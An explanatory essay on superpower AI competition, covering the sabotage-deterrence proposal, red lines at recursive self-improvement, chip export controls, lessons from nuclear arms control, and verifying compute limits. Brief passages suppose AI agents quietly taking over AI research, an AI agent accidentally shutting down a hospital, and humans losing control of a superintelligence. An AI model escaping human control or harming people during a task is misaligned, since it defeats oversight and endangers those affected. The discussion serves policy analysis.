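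MIRI adds that governments are often cautious, so a high chance of losing a huge investment might deter them even if the gamble looks good on average. But leaders who think the alternative is subjugation by a rival may gamble anyway.

### Seeing a rival's progress

A state can't threaten a project it doesn't know about. Hendrycks and Khoja think the biggest AI projects are hard to hide, because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They also think security at most AI companies is so lax that a capable government can find out what it wants to know.

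Wildeford and Delaney point out that this could change if developers learn to spread the work across many sites. Even a government that can see every data centre may not know how dangerous the AI inside is. MIRI notes that developers can't reliably predict how good their own next model will be at a task such as finding flaws in software, and that a model can improve considerably after its initial training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from stolen documents and overheard opinions.

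Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if recursions are rare. Suppose there is a 2% chance in a given year that a rival has begun one, and that spies would detect it 90% of the time but would also report one 5% of the time when there was none. An alarm would then be right only about 27% of the time, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually attack a project that had not begun a recursion.

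Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat that is supposed to secure them. The state could threaten something else until the rival opened its data centres, but the rival would see that as blackmail.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes war more likely but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence. They are partly right, since a frightened government might attack even if no one had proposed MAIM. But promising to attack when a rival crosses a line will put a government under more pressure to act on a doubtful report.

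### Where to draw the line

The recursion is supposed to serve as a red line, but a state could approach it in small steps. AI agents already write much of the code at AI companies. If they take over a little more of the research each month, it is hard to say when people stopped running it. MIRI, like Wildeford and Delaney, compares this to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor takes so little at a time that no single slice seems worth a war.

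A line drawn at the start of a recursion may also come too late. MIRI thinks a recursion could plausibly move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave time for sabotage. Neither side has much evidence, because nobody has seen a recursion, and a government that thinks it might have only weeks will want to act before one starts.

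MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Other countries can watch chip factories far more easily than they can judge what a model can do. But that limit would stop all development of advanced AI, including the useful kinds, and a state asked to give up that much has more reason to defy the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have suggested that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the limit by taking down the American power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice if the grid went down, and the uncertainty is about how the United States would respond. With AI, a state may not even know whether its rival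 has done what the red line forbids.

Another difficulty is that a state fears being left far behind. As IAPS observes, there is no fixed level of AI at which the United States would suddenly become supreme. If Chinese systems always stayed nearly as good, China would probably be safe. The line therefore depends on both countries' progress. China might tolerate an American project in January but find it intolerable in June because a Chinese project had stalled, even if the Americans had done nothing new.

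Mazarr doubts there will be any moment when a strike would be worthwhile. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, sooner in some fields than in others, with years between a discovery and its use. If he is right, the danger MAIM is meant to address is unlikely to appear. But he accepts that leaders who wrongly expected a sudden jump might behave as MAIM predicts.

### Would sabotage work, and would it last?

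Hendrycks and Khoja think today's AI projects are very vulnerable. Data centres are exposed, and the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Protecting both would take so much time and money that a developer would fall behind.

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues reply that there are too many targets. They think neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Only a few sites may be able to run the largest projects, so a state might not need to hit them all. But the rival could move its work elsewhere.

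MIRI thinks sabotage would do little more than delay a rival's AI. Developers can return to an earlier version of a damaged model, and a country can rebuild a data centre. In the two tabletop exercises MIRI describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but stopped neither. These were only games, however, and other war games, such as the one Katzke and Futerman cite, have often ended in open fighting.

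Sabotage that slows both sides can leave the trailing state further behind. Suppose one country needs 24 more months of work to reach superintelligence and its rival needs 31. At half speed, they would finish after 48 and 62 months, so the leader's seven-month head start would become 14 months. The extra time is valuable if the two governments use it to negotiate or make their systems safer. Otherwise, the leader has longer to exploit its advantage before the rival catches up.

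A state could also steal its rival's model. A defender of MAIM, in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, counts theft as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft destroys nothing, so it is less likely to start a war. But it leaves two countries with the dangerous model, which doesn't help if the main fear is that someone will lose control of it.

### Threatening a nuclear power

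China or the United States might reasonably doubt that the other would carry out such a threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would have to weigh that risk before attacking an American AI project. Its leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

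Current norms also weaken the threat of sabotage, because governments see training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as governments come to understand what superintelligence could do. They argue that a bid for total dominance is itself aggressive and that sabotage would be self-defence. Rehman and his colleagues instead called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Both descriptions could be accurate, but a government whose data centres had just been attacked would be unlikely to accept that the attack was self-defence.

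The threat of sabotage is much more believable from a state that expects superintelligence to defeat its nuclear deterrent than from one that could accept coming second. Mazarr and his colleagues add that the threat may stop working, because a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could prevent the attack.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what might push a state to attack a rival's AI project. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, summarises the paper as finding that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. The newsletter describes a dilemma for government advisers, because keeping leaders ignorant seems crazy, but leaders who fully grasp what AI might do may be more willing to start a war over it. The same dilemma applies to MAIM, since a leader who doubts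 that superintelligence matters won't make a believable threat to stop it.

For now, most leaders don't seem to see AI this way. According to Mazarr, American officials assume that their country is ahead and can stay ahead, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spy agencies and military hackers don't need convincing, because preparing operations against rivals is already their job. That makes covert sabotage believable, but a missile strike would need a decision by a country's leaders.

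### Keeping it from becoming a war

Each act of sabotage might carry only a small risk of war, but a state that can only delay its rival has to keep sabotaging it. If each act has a 2% chance of starting a war, ten acts carry a risk of about 18%. If both countries carry out ten acts, the risk rises to about 33%.

The ladder is meant to limit this danger by letting each side see what the other will do next. Mazarr and his colleagues think both governments would instead watch each other's AI with near-paranoia and end up in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that without any rules the governments would be just as frightened and would understand each other less. They add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work.

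A dispute in 2026 gave some idea of how such threats may sound to the other side. In August the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. The report recommended, among many other things, that the government run an exercise to work out when and how it might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes thought cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation and called missile strikes the most dangerous option.

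Testing an option in an exercise is not the same as recommending it, but the Chinese state newspaper Global Times did not make that distinction. It called talk of striking civilian data centres "indistinguishable from terrorism". Its article *Military strikes on China's data centers* also stressed that CNAS has long advised the American government and warned that its ideas could become policy. A state newspaper has its own reasons to sound outraged, so the article is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe. But it suggests that a government trying to explain its red lines calmly would have trouble coming across as calm.

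In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. TechRadar reports that the attacks knocked some American military capabilities offline, though it gives no details. The strikes confirm that data centres within range are hard to protect. But Iran was already at war, and it hit commercial facilities in neighbouring countries, so the strikes don't show that either superpower would dare to attack the other's data centres.

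### Should AI projects be easy to attack?

MAIM works only while each side's projects remain vulnerable, so Hendrycks and Khoja treat heavy fortification as a warning sign. Mazarr takes nearly the opposite approach, proposing that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, and that the United States also disperse, conceal and defend its AI systems so that an attack would achieve little. He calls this "Resilient Equilibrium", and it has much in common with Frelinger and Mueller's proposal.

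Whether protecting AI from sabotage adds to stability depends on what the AI can do, just as the effect of missile interceptors depends on whether they guard silos or cities. If AI mainly helps a country withstand attacks, protecting it should calm both sides, but if it is about to let its owner disarm everyone else, protecting it removes a rival's last chance to prevent that. Mazarr can recommend protection because he doesn't expect AI to bring any country to that point.

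Fortifying an exposed project could also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent, because a rival would want to strike before the defences were finished. But leaving projects exposed would make it harder to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, which *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for. A company would somehow have to keep out criminals while remaining open to sabotage by a foreign intelligence service.

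Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher alternative: the United States could fortify and hide its AI projects and threaten massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. It would preserve the chance of an outright American victory, which is what China would fear.

### Withholding chips

A state can also slow its rival's AI by limiting exports, without attacking anything. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, then made slower versions that the rules allowed, and a year later the government restricted those too. It has since loosened the controls, including those on Nvidia's H200 chip. In September 2026 CNAS (2026) still listed whether to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips as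 an open question in American policy.

The controls do seem to have hurt Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. But Chinese models have stayed within months of the best American ones. They might have been closer, or ahead, without the controls, but no one can measure that directly.

Critics think the controls encourage China to make its own chips. Suppose a country needs 800 units of computing power for a project. With imported chips it has 200 and doubles its supply every year, so it needs two years. Without imports it has only 50, and at the same rate it needs four years. But if the ban pushes it to invest so heavily that its supply triples every year, it needs only about two and a half. The ban has then delayed the project by about six months, and the country no longer depends on anyone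 else's chips.

There is some evidence that American export controls are pushing China to replace American chips with its own. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American rules, which suggests they were willing to accept worse chips for a while to help Chinese manufacturers. However, China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, long before these controls, so it would probably have tried to replace American chips eventually even without them.

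Withholding chips is much less likely to start a war than bombing a data centre, and a government can reverse it. But the better it works, the further behind China falls, and a widening gap would give China a reason to sabotage American projects. Selling China more chips would weaken that reason but also shrink the American lead.

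## What limits have rivals been able to agree on?

A government can restrict exports or sabotage a project without its rival's consent, but even bitter enemies have sometimes agreed on limits. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin explained in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that two states that disagree about nearly everything still share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, limiting the damage if one starts, and not wasting money preparing for it. The book uses "arms control" to mean any military cooperation that serves these aims, whether through treaties or unspoken restraint.

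Arms control in this sense isn't the same as disarmament. It may even mean letting a rival build more submarines, if they make both sides less afraid of a first strike. It also doesn't require much trust, because a deal can last as long as each side expects to do worse by breaking it. That expectation depends heavily on whether the other side would notice a violation.

### What made nuclear weapons possible to limit

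In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty and froze their missile launchers. Each could count the other's launchers in satellite photographs, because missile silos are large and take a long time to build. They also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide launchers from them. Satellite photographs couldn't show how many warheads were inside a missile, which is one reason the freeze covered only launchers.

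Later treaties used inspectors to count warheads. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could make up to ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could pick a missile and check how many warheads it carried.

Suppose a state secretly puts extra warheads on 10% of its missiles, and inspectors check ten missiles at random each year. They have a 65% chance of finding at least one violation in a year. If the state cheats on only 2% of its missiles, the chance is 18% in a year and 64% over five years. A small violation might therefore go unnoticed for years, but a few dozen extra warheads make little difference to a rival that has more than a thousand.

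Inspectors sometimes needed special equipment. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked alike from the outside, but the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the SS-20 and not the SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz explain that experts developed a detector so inspectors could tell the two missiles apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off.

Agreement was also easier once the two sides were roughly equal. In 1964 President Johnson proposed freezing the number of long-range missiles and bombers, but the Soviets were far behind and refused. By 1972 they had caught up in missile numbers, so a freeze no longer meant staying behind.

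### The intermediate-range missiles

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began replacing its old missiles aimed at Western Europe with the SS-20, which could move by road and carried three accurate warheads. NATO had no equivalent on land. Some European leaders doubted that an American president would risk American cities by firing long-range missiles in response to a Soviet attack on Europe.

In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983, and offered at the same time to negotiate limits on both sides' missiles. It was matching Soviet missiles partly so that it could give up its own in exchange for Soviet cuts. But the plan also reduced crisis stability, because 108 of the missiles were Pershing IIs, which could reach Soviet territory in about ten minutes.

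In 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviets scrapped all their missiles of this type. They refused, and many people thought he had expected them to. The following summer the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, went for a walk in the woods near Geneva and worked out a compromise of 75 launchers each in Europe. Both governments rejected it. In December 1982 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to cut the SS-20s facing Europe to 162, the number of British and French missiles, if the Americans deployed none.

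The American missiles began to arrive in November 1983, despite huge protests, and the Soviets walked out of the talks. Yet in December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty banning all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors watched the destruction and monitored the gates of a missile factory in each country.

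Supporters of the deployment say it produced the treaty. Before 1983 the Soviets offered only to reduce the SS-20 force, but afterwards they gave it up completely. The deployment also gave the United States missiles to offer in return, which it would not have had if the protesters had won.

The timing doesn't fit this argument well, though. The Soviets first responded to the American missiles by moving more of their own into Eastern Europe, and they accepted the treaty's main terms only after the American missiles had been in place for more than three years. Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, accepted intrusive inspections and much larger cuts than the Americans had to make. In February 1987 he also stopped insisting that any deal limit Reagan's missile defence plan, a condition that Sakharov, recently released from internal exile, had publicly urged him to drop. In 1988 Gorbachev announced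 large cuts in Soviet conventional forces without asking for anything in return, so he might have removed many of the SS-20s anyway.

The deployment and Gorbachev probably both mattered. The deployment gave him more reason to give up every SS-20, but both sides might well have kept their missiles under another Soviet leader. A single case can't show how much each contributed.

Building weapons to trade them away is risky as a general strategy. It works only if the owner is willing to give the weapon up, and armed services become attached to new weapons. In the 1970s Henry Kissinger promoted long-range cruise missiles partly as a bargaining chip, but the Pentagon then wanted to keep them. A state that built a powerful AI for this purpose would also be unable to prove that it had deleted every copy of the model, whereas it could crush a missile in front of inspectors.

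The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew. It accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and complained that China had never been bound by the limits.

### After New START

New START was already breaking down before it expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026, and Gulf Today (2026) reports that Trump did not respond to a Russian proposal to keep its limits for another year. The United States and Russia can now legally add warheads to missiles that carry fewer than they could. They can still count each other's silos by satellite, but neither has the right to inspect what is inside.

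On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration had no deadline, negotiating format or commitment to a new treaty, according to Gulf News' *Trump, Xi, Putin reaffirm nuclear war's catastrophic stakes at Shenzhen summit*. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* reports.

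Trump also spoke of reducing the number of nuclear weapons. The joint commitment, however, covered only risk and proliferation (Open Magazine's *‘A nuclear war cannot be won’*, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said there had been a "very robust discussion" about containing the growth of nuclear arsenals (News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026), but the leaders announced no result.

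Rivals' agreement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" is a poor guide to how they will act afterwards. Reagan and Gorbachev first agreed on those words in 1985, two years before they signed their missile treaty. The leaders of the five recognised nuclear powers, including Russia, repeated them in a joint statement in January 2022, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs claims much of the credit for that statement. The next month Russia invaded Ukraine and raised the alert level of its nuclear forces.

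China refuses three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller, and that gap makes a fair limit hard to find. A common ceiling of 1,000 warheads would make the United States scrap about 2,700, while China could add about 380. If each country cut its stockpile by a third, China would be left with about 410 warheads and the United States with about 2,470. China would probably reject the second plan because it would preserve the American lead, which is the same reason the Soviets rejected Johnson's freeze.

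### What the United States and China have agreed on AI

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent said that Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen, agreeing that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

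The new understanding is vague. Bessent also described it as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes, which is much broader. If a general approved an operation and a drone then chose its own targets, that would break the broad version but not the narrow one. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, asks whether approving an entire operation would be enough or whether a commander would have to confirm every strike.

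China's account is more cautious. The state news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

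The promise may still have some value, because neither leader wants a machine to start a war without him, so both have a reason to keep it even if no one is checking. Persuading a frightened rival that its enemy hasn't automated its launch orders is harder, and a spoken promise won't help much. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council also warned VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A person would then still be involved but would decide very little.

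In the other agreement, made in September 2026, the US and China set up a regular dialogue on what Trump calls "super intelligence" and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House did not define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Before the November meeting, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but did not say what they would be or when they would apply (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

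### A hotline is not a limit

Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after an important message from Khrushchev took about 12 hours to receive and decode during the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline made a misunderstanding less likely but did not limit any weapons, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing for more than 20 years.

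Fujimoto and Benz also distinguish arms limits from confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation. An AI incident channel is one such measure. If an American AI agent accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital, for example, a quick warning through the channel might keep China from treating the shutdown as an attack. The channel would not stop either country from building a more capable agent.

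Even this modest channel needs preparation. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff for the job. The channel also depends on each side answering the other's calls, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

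A warning also has to be believable. A state that had deliberately attacked a power grid would have good reason to call it an accident. Sharing records of what the AI did would help, but the records might reveal secrets about the system, and the other side might suspect tampering. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

### What would an AI limit count?

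A limit on AI needs something that inspectors can measure. Fujimoto and Benz observe that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check. Researchers are trying to predict what an AI system will do by examining its internal workings, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that other experts would generally accept.

Computing power is the most promising thing to measure. A treaty might ban training any model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. One of Nvidia's H100 chips, released in 2022, can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, so reaching that limit in 90 days would take about 32,000 of them. Including cooling, they would use about 45 megawatts, which is hard to hide.

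Inspectors would still have to tell banned training from permitted work in the same buildings. To make this possible, Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model they are training, and that developers keep records of each training run. Inspectors would check whether the fingerprints from a sample of chips matched the declared runs, repeating parts of the training if necessary.

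The sample could be small. If a country has a million chips and uses 32,000 of them for a banned run, a random sample of 93 has a 95% chance of including at least one of the 32,000. But the method fails if those chips are in a building that inspectors don't know about, so someone would have to track nearly every advanced chip from the factory onwards, including those China makes for itself. Chip makers would also have to add the fingerprinting feature.

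| What the limit covers | What inspectors could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of advanced chips | Factory output, sales and electricity use | Smuggled chips and secret factories |
| Size of a training run | Chip records and developers' logs | Undeclared sites and more efficient training methods |
| What a model can do | Test results | A stronger model that the developer kept back |
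| Whether a person orders an attack | Very little | A software change that removes the person |

Better training methods would also weaken any fixed limit. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, 4,000 chips could do the work of the original 32,000 after two years. The two countries would have to keep lowering the limit, and negotiations are slow. A limit would also have to cover improvements made after a model's initial training.

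A few hidden missiles don't upset the balance between two large arsenals, but a single hidden AI project might if superintelligence gave one state a decisive advantage. Inspectors would then have to catch almost every violation. If AI gives only a limited advantage, ordinary inspections might be enough, though governments would also have less reason to accept them.

Unequal positions also make agreement harder. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel covered by VOA that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A freeze on chips would preserve the American lead, while an equal limit would erase much of it. The United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips the week of the Shenzhen summit, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

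### Could anyone verify a slowdown?

The most prominent calls in 2026 to slow AI development have mostly not included a way to check that a rival is slowing down too. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay doubting that people could stay in control of a superintelligence far smarter than they are. He urged researchers to leave the "default path", but an inspector could not measure whether they had done so. Representative Yassamin Ansari shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reports.

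Congress could enforce a pause on American companies through courts and auditors, without an agreement with China. But this would not show what Chinese companies were doing. A joint pause would need to define "advanced" AI by something both countries could measure, such as the size of a training run. A ban on superintelligence is even harder to define, because no one knows which training run would produce it.

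Researchers at MIRI drafted a much more specific treaty in late 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the training limit, so smaller groups could do little harm by themselves. They would also fit in a large cupboard, which makes them much harder to find than missile silos. A country could probably find most large data centres and still miss many small groups of chips, although training a very large model across hundreds of those groups would be difficult.

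Even a well-monitored pause would be easy to reverse. After 1987 the superpowers crushed or burned their banned missiles and would have needed years to replace them. A company that pauses keeps its chips, staff and best model, and could start again the next day. To make a pause last, the two countries would have to give up very valuable equipment, either by removing chips from use or by putting them under joint control.

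Neither government seems close to accepting this. Trump says he opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has warned that dialogue must not drift towards global governance. The two governments might find it easier to tell each other about large training runs in advance. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests. A similar rule for AI would not slow either country down, but it would require them to define a large training run, and a later limit would need that definition too.
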